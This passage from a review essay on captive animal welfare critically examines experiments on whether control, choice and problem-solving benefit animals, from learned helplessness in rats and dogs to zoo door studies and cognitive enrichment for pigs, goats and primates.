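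The experiment with three groups of dogs cannot decide between these theories, because both predict that dogs with control will later escape as well as unshocked dogs and that dogs without control will do worse. The evidence for the revision comes from rats' brains, and Baratta and colleagues describe it. Prolonged shock excites cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. These cells release serotonin in other areas of the brain, which makes the rat more fearful and less inclined to fight or flee. The signals that excite the cells are equally strong whether or not the rat can end the shock. But when the rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects this and reduces the cells' response.

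Two experiments show that this circuit matters. In one, researchers switched off the prefrontal area while rats learned to end shocks by turning a wheel. The rats learned as fast as usual and ended just as many shocks, but later they were as passive and fearful as rats that had no control. In the other, researchers used a drug to activate the same area in rats that had no control. Those rats later escaped well. So the protection depends on whether the brain registers control.

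Until recently, nearly all of the work was on male rats. Control usually doesn't seem to protect females in the same way. They learn to turn the wheel equally well, but afterwards they are as fearful and as poor at escaping as females without control. Their brains handle the task mainly through a system for habits, which links the action to the situation regardless of whether the action causes the result. When researchers blocked one effect of dopamine in the prefrontal area, the females relied more on the system for goal-directed action and got the same protection as males. Any claim that control benefits animals in general has to account for these results in females.

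The revised theory also explains why the effects of a single session wear off. The overactive serotonin cells return to normal within a few days, whereas something the rats had learned about the world should affect them for longer. Immunisation lasts longer. Male rats that could control shocks at 35 days old were still protected against the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, as adults. Control over shocks also protected rats against the effects of defeat by another rat a week later, in a different room with different experimenters.

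Not everyone accepts the revision. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) argues that there is not enough evidence to deny that helplessness is learned, and *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (2025) still describes helplessness as something that animals learn from repeated failure. The two processes could also coexist. A dog might become passive because of the shocks and separately learn that pressing panels is useless. The clearest finding from the brain experiments is that control actively protects an animal, at least in male rats, and this holds on either view.

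On the original theory, lack of control did the damage, so it should have done some damage even where nothing bad happened. Baratta and colleagues recall that in the 1960s they expected uncontrollable food to interfere with learning in the same way as uncontrollable shock. On the revised theory, the harm itself does the damage and control partly protects against it. These experiments therefore give no reason to expect that a captive animal that never meets prolonged harm will become passive merely because a keeper decides everything.

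*Choice and control for animals in captivity* (Kurtycz, 2015) suggests that captive animals may develop learned helplessness because they have so little control over food, light, temperature and company. On the revised theory, this would be more plausible for animals in bad conditions, such as a hungry sow that cannot turn around, than for a gorilla in a good zoo. Having control might still prepare the gorilla to cope with a later illness, move or hostile newcomer, as it did for the immunised rats. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such events are.

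Control does not protect against every effect of shocks. Rats like sugar water less and run less in their wheels after shocks, whether or not they could end them. Researchers often treat a loss of interest in sweet things as a sign that an animal takes less pleasure in life.

### Rats and monkeys that earned their own food

The shock experiments don't show whether an animal that has good things is better off if it also controls them. Engberg and colleagues (1972) tested the effects of uncontrollable food on pigeons. Some birds got grain by stepping on a pedal, and others got it at intervals no matter what they did. The birds with free grain were later slower to start pecking a lit disk for food, and the researchers asked whether this was "learned laziness". However, birds that get food at unpredictable times may learn to wait beside the feeder, which would also delay their pecking even if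 they weren't lazy.

Joffe, Rawson and Mulick (1973) raised rats in cages with levers that produced food and water and changed the lighting. Yoked rats in identical cages got the same food, water and lighting without controlling them. The researchers then put each rat in an open field, a bare arena with nowhere to hide. Frightened rats tend to defecate more and move less there, and by these measures the rats raised with control were less fearful. The result suggests that control over ordinary provisions can affect an animal's emotions even if it grows up without threats.

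A similar experiment shows that this finding may be fragile. In *Emotionality and Intelligence in the Hooded Rat*, Vasiljkovich (1971) kept 24 young male rats in cages with levers for 20, 30, 40 or 50 days. For each period, three rats shared a cage where pressing one lever delivered a small pellet and pressing the other released water for 0.7 seconds. Another three shared a cage where the levers did nothing, and they got food or water whenever the first three earned it. Afterwards, each rat spent four minutes a day in an open-field test for six consecutive days.

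After 20 and 50 days, the rats with working levers were less fearful than their yoked partners. After 30 days there was no difference, and after 40 days the yoked rats were less fearful. Vasiljkovich suspects that new cages without familiar smells affected the 30-day rats and that building noise affected the 40-day rats. Both are possible, but such explanations are easy to find after a disappointing result. The groups were also very small. Three rats shared each cage, so each comparison was between only two cages, and one quarrelsome rat or noisy room could have determined the result. A rat could also rely on its cage-mates' presses and never use a lever itself.

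The other measures mostly gave little support to the idea that control helps. Rats with working levers weighed more than their partners when they left the cages, but the difference had disappeared by later weighings, and they did no better in a series of mazes. An earlier study by Radloff at the same university usefully included a group with unlimited free food and water. Vasiljkovich reports that Radloff's rats with levers gained more weight, were less fearful and were better at reversing a learned habit, but that problems with the methods left these results inconclusive.

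The weight difference may be due to timing, as with the heat that came when Bo was already warm. In the 1960s, the psychologist Russell Church made a similar criticism of yoking. Maier and Seligman replied that it did not apply to them, since they were studying the yoked animals and used the others only for comparison. The timing still differs whichever group is being studied, but in shock experiments this may matter little, because the end of a shock is welcome at any moment. It matters much more with pleasant things. Rats press for pellets when they are hungry, but their yoked partners may be asleep when the pellets drop.

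Better timing would be an indirect benefit of control, and a keeper who noticed when each rat was hungry could provide it without a lever. To show that control matters beyond timing, an experiment would need to provide something the animals want about equally at any time.

Vasiljkovich describes an experiment by McCall (1967) in which some rats had objects that moved when touched, and others had objects that looked the same but stayed put. In an open-field test, the rats with movable objects behaved more like animals from enriched cages. They may have benefited from making something happen, or simply from having something that moved. Vasiljkovich points out that yoking could separate these explanations. The objects in a second cage would move whenever the rats in the first cage pushed theirs.

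Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) studied rhesus monkeys, whose early development is closer to ours. They raised infants in small groups of peers. Some groups could operate devices that delivered food, water and treats, while yoked groups received the same things with no control over them. When the monkeys were several months old, the researchers showed them a mechanical toy monster, put them in an unfamiliar playroom and separated them from their companions. The monkeys that had grown up with control got over their fear of the toy sooner, explored the playroom more and coped more actively during some of the separations.

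This is the most impressive of the experiments with pleasant events. It used several different tests, and better-timed treats cannot easily explain why a monkey would get used to a toy monster faster. Like immunisation in rats, it suggests that experience of control prepares a young animal for later trouble, and here the experience involved no harm. But the infants had no mothers. A mother who comes when her infant calls gives it control over something important, so monkeys with normal mothers might gain less from a treat dispenser. Also, the advantage appeared when something frightening or upsetting happened, so it does not show that the monkeys with control were happier on ordinary days.

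### Marmosets with a light switch

Buchanan-Smith and Badihi (2012) gave laboratory marmosets control over extra light in their everyday cages, and compared them with yoked marmosets that got the same light at the same times. Kurtycz reports that calm activity increased significantly when the marmosets had control, even compared with the yoked group. Englund and Cronin add that the extra light, or light and heat, improved the marmosets' activity patterns and scent marking even without control, and that control improved them further.

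So the extra light helped the marmosets, and control over it helped more. Because the animals already had food and shelter and what they controlled was a pleasant addition, this experiment bears more closely on whether lavish care is enough than the other yoked experiments described here. But it measured only behaviour, and we cannot be sure that a marmoset that moves about calmly feels better. Timing is also a problem, as it was with food, since only the marmosets with the switch could have a bright cage when active and a dim one when resting.

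J. Lee Kavanau's work on white-footed mice, published in 1967, suggests that animals do not always accept a change they want if someone else makes it, so timing is not all that matters. Kavanau kept the mice in enclosures where they could press levers to change the light or to start and stop a motor that turned their running wheel. The mice often turned the motor on and ran, but when Kavanau turned it on or off, they reversed what he had done. If he made the light brighter, they dimmed it, and if he dimmed it, they made it brighter, sometimes beyond the level they otherwise chose. When he put mice back in their nest during the day, they left at once, although they would normally have stayed there to sleep.

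If Kavanau's mice had simply disliked bright light and running on a motorised wheel, they would have had no reason to undo the dimming or keep starting the motor. We would expect this behaviour if they cared who made the change, or at least wanted to keep their surroundings as they had arranged them. It is some of the most striking evidence that control can matter to an animal apart from the thing it controls.

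Surprise could also explain why the mice reversed the imposed changes. A sudden change is startling, and an alarmed mouse may try to restore the previous state without caring about control. A change the mouse makes itself doesn't surprise it. A mouse may also leave the nest because a human hand has reached into it. Researchers could test the role of surprise by giving a warning signal a few seconds before each imposed change. If the mouse then left the light and the wheel alone, surprise would explain the reversals better than a wish for control.

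Even if the mice wanted control, those without levers were not necessarily worse off, since a mouse that has never had a light switch may not miss one. But when Coover and colleagues (1973) trained rats to prevent a shock and then stopped them from making the response, the rats' stress hormones rose even though no shock came. The rats may have feared one, so this doesn't prove that they missed having control for its own sake. It does suggest some caution about giving a captive animal a switch and later taking it away.

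### Harms and benefits compared

The evidence that control helps is much stronger for harms than for benefits. One laboratory gave inescapable shocks to about 150 dogs within a few years, and researchers have since found related effects in animals as different as flies and monkeys. In rats, they know which brain cells are involved and, by acting on those cells, can remove or produce the protection that control gives. Recent findings, including those from the experiments with female rats, have changed this old line of research.

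The main yoked experiments on how control over pleasant events affects animals' welfare date from 1971, 1973, 1986 and 2012. They differ in species, age, measures and what the animals controlled, so none repeats another except the two with rats, whose results only partly agree. Three of the four results favour control and the fourth is mixed, but small studies that find no effect can easily go unpublished. The mixed results come from Vasiljkovich's master's thesis, which may be why they are on record at all.

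The two groups of experiments also measure different things. The shock experiments mostly compare how badly animals are damaged, and control can look very valuable when animals without it get ulcers. Marmosets without control still had the extra light and were probably better off than before. Control there improved a life that was already reasonably comfortable, and that kind of benefit is harder to detect and may be smaller. The large effects in the shock experiments are therefore a poor guide to what control would do in a well-run zoo.

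Researchers could test control over benefits much more rigorously with existing methods. They could run the Ana and Bo experiment on many pairs of adult animals in good, varied enclosures, using small treats and new objects as well as warmth, with a tone before each event. They could also include a group that got everything from a keeper who paid close attention to what each animal seemed to want. After several months, observers who did not know which animals had control could compare the animals' behaviour, health and judgement bias. If the animals with control did no better than the keeper's group, good care would have matched what control gave them.

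## Does an animal benefit from options it seldom uses?

People who recommend choice for captive animals make two claims. One is that choice lets animals get what they prefer. The other is that having a choice is good for them even if they would have received the same thing anyway. If a keeper always guessed right and gave an animal everything it wanted, but nothing to choose between, only the second claim would imply that the animal was missing something.

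Suppose a keeper offers a tapir willow and hay every day, and the tapir only ever eats the willow. If choice matters only because it lets the tapir get what he prefers, a keeper who has noticed his preference can stop bringing the hay without making him worse off. If having a choice matters in its own right, he is worse off without the hay, even though he never ate it.

Few people would dispute that animals do better when they get what they prefer. Englund and Cronin cite the biologist Marian Dawkins, who proposed that the simplest way to ensure good welfare is to keep animals healthy and give them what they want. Offering options is a convenient way to find out what they want, especially as preferences can change. In *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2021) likewise argue that freedom may benefit animals by giving them access to the resources they need. Whether choice itself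 benefits animals is much harder to test, because adding an option nearly always adds something else too.

### Two keys or one

The usual test offers an animal two routes to the same reward, only one of which includes a choice. In a 1970 experiment by Voss and Homzie, described in *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (Perdue, Evans and colleagues, 2014), rats preferred a maze path that offered several routes over a direct path with the same outcome. Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, let pigeons peck at white keys to bring up either one lit key or two. The pigeons preferred two, although each lit key gave food on the same schedule. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, got the same result with hens.

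Two lit keys also give a bird more to look at than one. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, therefore lit four keys both with and without free choice. Only green keys gave food. With free choice, the pigeon got three green keys and one red, and without it, one green and three red. The pigeons still preferred free choice. But green meant food, so three green keys may simply have been more attractive than one. Pigeons are also drawn to arrangements they haven't seen recently, and in later experiments this influenced them more than the number of usable keys did.

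A rat that keeps using two routes will also know another way if one is blocked, so its preference might come from an urge to gather information, like the starlings' digging. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023) calls Voss and Homzie's conclusion that choice has intrinsic value "open to debate".

Animals don't always prefer to choose. Perdue and colleagues describe pigeons that could have a small reward soon or a larger one later. When the small reward was reasonable, the birds preferred to have both on offer. When it was too poor to be a real alternative, they preferred the route that offered only the larger reward. Long-tailed macaques in a similar test did not avoid choosing, and they favoured free choice more as the number of good alternatives grew. In Ritvo's *Do Great Apes Choose to Choose?*, three orangutans at first preferred a route that included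 a choice, but their preferences varied in two control conditions. Ritvo concludes that orangutans differ in how much they like choosing and that other factors can outweigh that preference.

### Monkeys that set their own task order

Perdue and colleagues came closer than anyone else to isolating the act of choosing. Their six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys used a joystick to earn food pellets at four computer tasks, such as chasing a moving circle or matching pictures. At the start of each round, the monkey picked one of two icons. One icon let it do the tasks in any order, and the other left the order to the computer. Either way, the monkey had to finish all four tasks, and because they were easy, it earned about the same number of pellets.

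In some tests the computer's order was random. In others, the computer copied the order that the monkey had last chosen, which in effect yoked the monkey to itself. When the icons changed after every 30 choices, no monkey showed a reliable preference in either kind of test. Perdue and colleagues then gave the monkeys about 480 choices with each pair of icons, with three pairs in each kind of test. The table shows how many monkeys chose their own order significantly more than half the time.

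| Alternative to choosing the order | First pair of icons | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 7 of 11 monkeys | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Copy of the monkey's own last order | 1 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

By the third pair of icons, every monkey clearly preferred choosing the order of its tasks to being given a random one, and opted to choose in 67% to 99% of rounds. But this may be because choosing got them an order they liked. As Perdue and colleagues acknowledge, a monkey that does its quickest tasks first gets its food sooner.

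The copied order removes that advantage, and most of the preference disappeared. With the last pair of icons, four of the five rhesus monkeys preferred to choose, but none of the capuchins did. Two capuchins had preferred to choose with the second pair only. So only some of the monkeys kept their preference for choice against a copy of their own order, although Englund and Cronin's summary attributes this to the monkeys in general.

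Some results also show a preference for the copied order, which the statistical test missed because it was designed to detect only a preference for choosing. With the first pair of icons, the capuchins Logan and Nala took the copied order in 77% and 63% of rounds. Each had about 480 rounds, so chance is very unlikely to explain these results. Perdue and colleagues nevertheless write that no monkey preferred the copied order. Across all 31 comparisons with a copied order, the monkeys chose to choose in an average of 51% of rounds.

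Logan may just have liked one of the pictures. If so, some of the preferences for choosing may also have been preferences for a picture. But the rhesus monkeys' average rose from 50% with the first pair to 58% with the third, which could mean that they were slowly learning what the icons did and liked having the choice. These monkeys could already decide when and whether to work, so choosing the order gave them only a little more choice.

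Choosing may affect how animals perform as well as what they prefer. In an earlier experiment by Beran and colleagues (2007), capuchins did better on some aspects of some tasks when they set the order themselves than when the computer set it, even if the computer followed their established preferences. That suggests choosing increased their motivation, but a higher score on a computer task doesn't show that a monkey's life is going better.

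### Options that disappear

Englund and Cronin also describe an experiment by Perdue and Brown in which capuchins chose between two icons that gave the same average reward but differed in risk. Each time a monkey picked one icon, the other shrank. Picking the shrunken icon restored it to full size, but it eventually vanished if the monkey kept picking the other one. The capuchins periodically picked the icon they liked less before it could vanish.

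So the monkeys accepted a little less of what they preferred in order to keep an option they seldom used. Englund and Cronin take this as evidence that animals value having choices more than the options themselves. But the monkeys may have kept both icons so that they could switch if the better one stopped yielding rewards. The shrinking icon may also have attracted their attention simply because it was changing. A control condition in which the icon shrank but never vanished would show whether the monkeys were responding to the threat of losing it.

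Options that animals seldom use could still be worth providing as insurance, just as we keep fire exits that almost nobody uses. An option can also be valuable because of the few times the animal does use it, as with the mink that spent little time in their swimming baths but worked hard to reach them. Both reasons hold even if choosing has no value apart from what it leads to.

### Bears, pandas and apes with an open door

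Zoos often have rooms behind the scenes, so researchers can compare an animal's behaviour when the door is open and when it is shut. Ross (2006), in *Issues of choice and control*, made this comparison with two sibling polar bears. Both bears showed less stereotypic behaviour and more social play when they had access to their indoor dens. According to Kurtycz, they used the dens less than 2% of the time available, which would be under ten minutes in an eight-hour day. Englund and Cronin infer that the bears benefited from having the choice rather than from the dens themselves.

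The design can't support that conclusion. The bears had six weeks without access followed by six weeks with it (Ritchie, 2019, *Captive Polar bears*). Anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the weather or the number of visitors, could have changed their behaviour. Ross acknowledges that the results come from "just two bears". A few minutes in the den might also be enough to get away from a crowd or from the other bear.

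An open door could help the bears even when neither goes through it. Ritchie describes two other captive polar bears, both female, that avoided each other over 106 hours of observation. A bear that knows it can leave may be more willing to play with its sibling. In that case, the door would help by making play safer, not because bears like having options.

Owen, Swaisgood and colleagues (*Enclosure choice and well‐being in giant pandas*, 2005) compared four pandas when they had to stay in the exhibit and when they could also go into their bedrooms. With free access they were less agitated and had less cortisol in their urine, though they were active for just as long. The hormone result makes this stronger evidence than behaviour alone. However, the pandas used the bedrooms 33% of the time they were available, so this was not a seldom-used option. The bedrooms also added space and were out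 of public view, either of which might explain the benefit. Two American black bears at the North Carolina Zoo likewise paced less and foraged more on days when they had access to extra areas. Their keepers alternated the two kinds of day, so a change of season is unlikely to explain the difference, but the extra space might.

Kurtycz also cites a study of goats and sheep in a petting zoo. The animals showed less undesirable behaviour when they had a space to retreat from people, and escape from visitors is an even more obvious explanation here. Researchers could separate escape from choice by opening the retreat on some of the days when the zoo is closed. If the retreat helped only when there were visitors, the animals probably valued getting away from them.

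Kurtycz and two colleagues studied chimpanzees and gorillas at Lincoln Park Zoo in Chicago. They tried to remove the effect of the extra space by comparing only sessions in which the apes stayed indoors, with the door to the outside either open or shut. There were apparently six chimpanzees and nine gorillas, judging by the published statistics. With the door open, the chimpanzees were less inactive and showed more social behaviour, such as grooming. The gorillas were more inactive, handled objects less and fed less.

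Kurtycz interprets both changes as good, since the chimpanzees were more sociable and the gorillas seemed calmer. That may be right, but if either more or less activity can count as an improvement, the study was almost certain to find one. The chimpanzees also showed more self-directed behaviour, a category that often includes scratching, which can be a sign of anxiety in primates.

Studying only apes that stayed indoors also creates a problem. An ape that wanted to be outside could leave when the door was open, which removed that session from the data, but the same ape was still counted when the door was shut. The apes observed with an open door were therefore more likely to be where they wanted to be, and any improvement could come from that rather than from having a choice. Case Western Reserve University's *How can animals in captivity live better?* reports that the apes could go out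 on days between 30 and 80°F (about −1 to 27°C). If the door stayed shut mainly on colder or hotter days, the weather may also explain some of the difference.

How much of an enclosure an animal uses is a poor guide to how much it needs. In *Space use selectivity by chimpanzees and gorillas in an indoor/outdoor enclosure*, Ross, Calcutt and colleagues (2011) used four years of data on 23 apes and found that chimpanzees spent half their time in 3.2% of the usable space and gorillas in 1.5%. Removing the rest could still harm them, because they needed room to move between places and keep away from one another, and their favourite spots may have been good partly because of what was around them.

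### Thirteen papers

Rust, Clegg and Fernandez (2024), in *The voice of choice*, searched three databases for experiments on whether choice improves welfare. They included a paper only if its experiment offered animals at least two options at the same time and compared this with a condition without choice. They found 13 such papers. Most concerned access to parts of an enclosure, food or enrichment devices, and reported improvements in behaviour or physiology. A couple had unclear or neutral results.

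This is mildly encouraging, but 13 papers is very few to cover zoos, farms and laboratories. A paper could also meet the review's criteria without separating the effect of having a choice from the effect of what the animal gets by choosing. For example, an experimenter could give some monkeys bananas and others a choice of bananas or grapes. If the monkeys with a choice did better, it might be because they liked grapes.

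"Choice and control" has become a standard phrase in animal care. Neufuss, Pullen and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes*, make it one of nine categories for assessing apes' care. Wemelsfelder (2025), in *Animal agency*, includes exercising choice in a concept of agency meant for the Scottish Government's guidelines on enrichment. Brevard Zoo tells visitors that it gives its animals "meaningful choices", adding that leaves on a branch are meaningful to a giraffe but not to Martha, its alligator.

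Martha's case shows why counting options can mislead. A zoo could double the number in her enclosure without offering anything she wants. But the weak evidence isn't a reason to keep doors shut. Opening a door to an existing room costs little, and the animal may well benefit even if researchers can't yet say whether it values the room, the escape or the choice. Better evidence matters more when an option is expensive, or when a zoo must choose between adding it and providing something else the animal needs.

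### Too many options, and options taken away

People are sometimes less satisfied when they choose from a large selection, and Englund and Cronin say it is unclear whether this is true of other animals. They suggest that each extra option is probably worth less than the one before. Marmosets scratched less, played more and showed less agitated movement after their surroundings became more complex and gave them more choice and control. But all three increased together, so the result cannot show how many options are best.

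Extra options can change how animals choose. Parrish and colleagues (2018) describe bees choosing between two artificial flowers, one with a 40 mm tube and 2 microlitres of nectar, the other with a 50 mm tube and 3 microlitres. Adding a third flower, with 3 microlitres at the end of a 100 mm tube, made the bees favour the 50 mm flower more. Jays responded to extra options in a similar way. This makes it harder to learn what an animal wants by offering it more things, because its choice between two of them may depend on a third that it seldom picks.

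Extra complexity may also lead animals to make worse choices. In a standard task, an animal chooses between two equal pieces of food. If it first takes the one that would otherwise disappear, it can have the other as well, but if it first takes the permanent one, it gets only that. Babb, Pretôt and colleagues, in *Added complexity inhibits tufted capuchin monkeys' selection of ephemeral options*, found that capuchins were less likely to pick the disappearing option when the task was more complex. The monkeys therefore got less food than they could have, but this does not show that they felt overwhelmed. To test for choice overload, researchers could offer the same animals two, six and 20 foods on different days and measure signs of stress as well as what they eat.

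Zoos will sometimes have to withdraw an option, for instance when a den needs repairs, and Englund and Cronin call for research on what this does to the animals. Stress hormones rose in the rats that could no longer prevent a shock, which is one reason for caution. Withdrawal also affects how we interpret the door studies. If the polar bears had been used to going into their dens, the first six weeks measured the effect of losing access. Bears that had never had dens might have paced less, and opening a door might have helped them less.

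Most research on choice and control has been on primates. Englund and Cronin suggest that primates may be especially sensitive to choice, because most evolved with varied diets and habitats and complicated social lives. It may also be easier for us to imagine what choice means to a monkey than to a fish. Englund and Cronin call for more work on reptiles, amphibians, fish and invertebrates. Pigeons and hens also showed an interest in having options in the preference tests, but those experiments did not measure welfare.

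Rust, Phillips and Fernandez (*Autonomy in action*, 2026) have developed a way for seals, sea lions and dolphins to choose between rewards during training or between enrichment items. They leave the effect on welfare to future research. A trainer could test this effect by letting each animal choose on some days and giving it whatever it last chose on others, as the computer did for the monkeys. Because tastes change from day to day, the trainer would also need to check that the animal still wanted what it had chosen before.

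## When does difficulty help an animal, and when does it frustrate?

Harry Harlow, who raised the infant macaques that rocked alone in their cages, also found evidence that monkeys like having something to solve. In 1950 he reported that rhesus macaques explored mechanical puzzle boxes with latched doors for up to ten hours. They eventually learned to open the doors, though they got no food for doing so, according to Clark (2017) in *Cognitive Enrichment and Welfare*.

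Psychologists at the time mostly explained behaviour by outside rewards and punishments, or by drives such as hunger that an animal acts to reduce. Neither easily explains why a monkey would fiddle with a latch for hours for no reward. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how such findings led to the idea of intrinsic motivation, which means doing something out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity rather than for a separate reward. Harlow also found that adding a reward could disrupt this kind of activity instead of increasing it.

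Robert Woodworth anticipated the idea, writing about the "pleasure of being a cause" by 1918 (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019). In 1959 White, whose competence theory came up earlier as an explanation of contrafreeloading, argued that play and exploration come from a need to have an effect on one's surroundings. Edward Deci then tested the idea in people. In 1971 he gave 24 participants interesting puzzles in three sessions and paid half of them a dollar per puzzle in the second session. When left alone in the third session, with magazines to read instead, the people he had paid lost more of their interest in the puzzles than the others did, though the difference was only marginally significant. Deci measured how long people spent on a task when nobody was watching or paying them, which is close to what Harlow recorded in his monkeys.

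Harlow's result shows that the monkeys wanted to handle the boxes, but not that they liked solving them, and laboratory monkeys may have had little else to do. A 1999 study that Clark describes gives slightly stronger evidence. Long-tailed macaques sometimes left the food they had just worked out of a transparent maze and went to a more complex maze instead. They weren't working only to eat, though the second maze may have attracted them because it was different rather than harder.

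### Skill and difficulty

Meehan and Mench (2007) argue that whether a problem is good for an animal depends on how its difficulty compares with the animal's skill. They adapted a model from research on human happiness, which gives four outcomes:

| | Few or easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill | Apathy | Anxiety |
| High skill | Boredom | Flow |

Flow is the satisfaction of being absorbed in a task that stretches one's abilities without exceeding them. Clark notes that researchers have so far reported it only in people. Meehan and Mench accept that almost any real problem causes some frustration and stress. They consider this a necessary part of good enrichment, as long as the animal has the skills and resources to solve the problem.

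The model is useful mainly because it predicts that the same puzzle can help one animal and harm another. It is too crude to describe every animal with little to do. A mother bear in her snow den, for example, has few problems to solve but is not necessarily apathetic or bored.

In *Environmental Challenge and Animal Agency*, Špinka and Wemelsfelder put more weight on what the animal gains from working on a problem. They think the value lies in acting on its own initiative and in gaining competence, meaning skills and strategies it can use on later problems. Solving a problem would then be pleasant at the time and make the next one easier. Špinka later added a more speculative benefit, that competence gives an animal a richer awareness of itself. He also warns that competence can leave an animal worse off if it later moves to a barren pen, much as losing enrichment can.

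Giving animals problems to solve is known as cognitive enrichment. Clark's 2011 definition requires that the task uses skills the species has evolved, lets the animal solve problems and control something, and goes with better scores on a validated measure of welfare. As with the definition of challenge, the last condition makes it hard to refute the claim that cognitive enrichment improves welfare, so it is more useful to ask which tasks meet the definition. A 2007 review found puzzles in only 4% of laboratory enrichment studies, 3% of zoo studies and no farm studies, though research has grown since.

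### Pigs that answer to a jingle

Some of the most thorough experiments come from a German farm-animal institute, where Puppe, Ernst and colleagues built feeders that call pigs one at a time. *From operant learning to cognitive enrichment in farm animal housing* (Manteuffel, Langbein and Puppe, 2009) describes eight growing pigs that shared a pen with four feeding stations, each with a loudspeaker, a food dispenser and a button. At first, whenever a pig wandered up to a station, the station played that pig's own jingle just before giving it food. Later, the pig got food only if it went to the station that was playing its jingle. In the last stage it also had to push the button with its snout, and the number of pushes per portion gradually rose.

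After several weeks, these pigs had more antibodies in their blood than conventionally fed pigs, and their wounds healed faster. They spent less time nosing other pigs' bellies, an abnormal behaviour, and seemed less anxious in an open field.

It is much less clear that solving the problem made the pigs healthier. The pigs that answered calls also ate small portions spread over the day, walked more, and could eat without others pushing in. They could tell from the jingle when food was available, and from silence when they could rest. Any of this might improve a pig's health. Manteuffel and colleagues themselves say that the animals should be compared with others that get the same reward without having to think for it, and conventionally fed pigs don't meet that condition. A better control would be a pig that hears a jingle and finds a portion in front of it each time a partner in another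 pen earns one.

The same institute gave dwarf goats a water dispenser with a choice of four shapes on a screen. Pressing the button for the right shape released some water. A goat that guessed needed about four presses per drink on average, and it could try as often as it liked, so goats that were slow to learn still got enough to drink.

The goats' resting heart rate rose with their first task of this kind, but not with later ones. Changes in the variability of their heartbeat suggested that they relaxed as they mastered a task. Learning may therefore be mildly stressful at first and benefit the goat only once it knows what to do. Heart rate can't show whether a goat enjoyed mastering the task or was only relieved to stop making mistakes.

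In a 2009 experiment by Langbein and colleagues, goats could get water by pressing a screen or by drinking from an ordinary pipe. Clark reports that they still directed a third of their responses to the screen. By the standard used earlier for animals that work when free food is available, this shows that the goats were willing to work, but not that they preferred it. Some of their pressing may also have been habit.

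### Excited heifers and frustrated beagles

Hagen and Broom (2004) used a yoked design to find out whether cattle react to their own success. Six young Holstein-Friesian heifers could learn to open a gate that led to food, while others reached the food without learning to open anything. Heifers that had learned to open the gate behaved more excitedly and had higher heart rates. Clark compares this to the "Eureka effect", the pleasure people feel when they suddenly find an answer, and Špinka cites the study as evidence that learning is pleasant in itself.

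That is possible, but exertion or alarm may also speed up the heart. Clark suggests that the heifers were excited because food was coming, and an animal that opens the gate itself knows this sooner, as Ana knew when the lamp would light. Five of the six heifers learned the task, so the researchers couldn't compare those that succeeded with those that failed. Cattle may also find it stressful to be away from the herd, as Manteuffel and colleagues point out, and this makes signs of arousal harder to read.

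McGowan and colleagues (2014) ran a similar experiment with laboratory beagles. The dogs had devices to operate, including a children's piano, and the reward was food or time with a person or another dog. Dogs that had learned to get the reward by their own actions wagged their tails more and moved about more when they succeeded. Dogs in the control group showed signs of frustration, such as mouthing the device.

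A piano that does nothing may annoy a dog, as the useless button might have annoyed Bo. Some of the difference may therefore come from the control dogs' irritation rather than the other dogs' pleasure in success. The dogs also responded most positively when the reward was food, but the type of reward shouldn't have mattered much if success were all that excited them.

Both experiments concern brief excitement, which may or may not improve an animal's life overall. A study of frustrated cats in a rescue shelter examined longer-term effects. Trainers taught some of the cats to touch a person's hand with a paw, and these cats later seemed more contented and caught fewer infections than untrained cats. But the trained cats also had a trainer's company, which might help a lonely cat even if it learned nothing.

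### Mazes, joysticks and touchscreens

Hal Markowitz began putting machines into zoo enclosures in the 1970s. Gibbons and Diana monkeys in his exhibits pulled one lever, then had to rush several metres to a second to get food. A mandrill raced visitors to press a lit button. Markowitz reported that the gibbons became more active and fought less. But one Diana monkey followed exactly the same path to the apparatus each time, although the task didn't require it. In a later study, a rhesus macaque pressed a switch for food about 130,000 times in a week, an average of roughly once every five seconds, day and night.

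Computer tasks have had better results in some monkeys. Washburn and Rumbaugh (1992) found that laboratory rhesus macaques chose to play joystick games for more than nine hours a day, even with other objects to handle. The games replaced some aggression, excessive grooming and stereotypic behaviour, and reduced signs of distress more than toys or even cage-mates did. In a troop of about 26 Guinea baboons that could use computers at any hour, computer use was associated with less cortisol in their saliva and friendlier behaviour. The troop also completed hundreds to thousands of trials a day, and Clark asks whether the baboons had become obsessed. Sulawesi macaques in a zoo showed no change in self-directed behaviour, such as scratching, when they did computer tasks.

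Clark and her colleagues tried to test problem-solving without food. They gave six zoo chimpanzees a vertical maze containing either nuts, which they could get out, or wooden tokens, which they could not. The chimpanzees used the maze more when it held tokens, and played together more when the maze was present. Six male dolphins likewise preferred an underwater maze with a rubber ball that stayed inside to one with a gelatine ball they could remove. Clark takes the chimpanzees' result as evidence that some animals seek out problems without needing an outside reward. But the animals may have used these mazes more because a token or rubber ball was always there to push around, whereas a maze was empty once the nut or gelatine ball was out. Refilling the maze as soon as an animal emptied it would make the test fairer.

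These devices also suited only some of the animals. Two of the six male dolphins did most of the work on their maze, and five females at the same facility never used it, even after training. An animal has to care about the problem as well as have the skill to solve it, and *Marine mammal cognition and captive care* (2013) lists motivation as a second requirement. Two male chimpanzees used their maze a lot while the oldest female barely touched it, even though the researchers had put in three copies so that no one animal could monopolise it. The chimpanzees scratched more when the maze was there, but not while using it, perhaps because watching others play was stressful.

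Browning and Veit are optimistic about computers for animals, and mention sun bears that prefer computerised enrichment to other kinds. They also describe orangutans at Zoo Atlanta that first matched pictures for food and later painted on a touchscreen for no reward. Yet they discuss several ways in which such technology could go wrong:

- designers may build what people think an animal wants;
- a screen may replace companions or real activities that the animal needs more;
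- an animal may have to play to get its food;
- individuals may fight over a device, as some orangutans have;
- equipment is expensive, and large animals break it.

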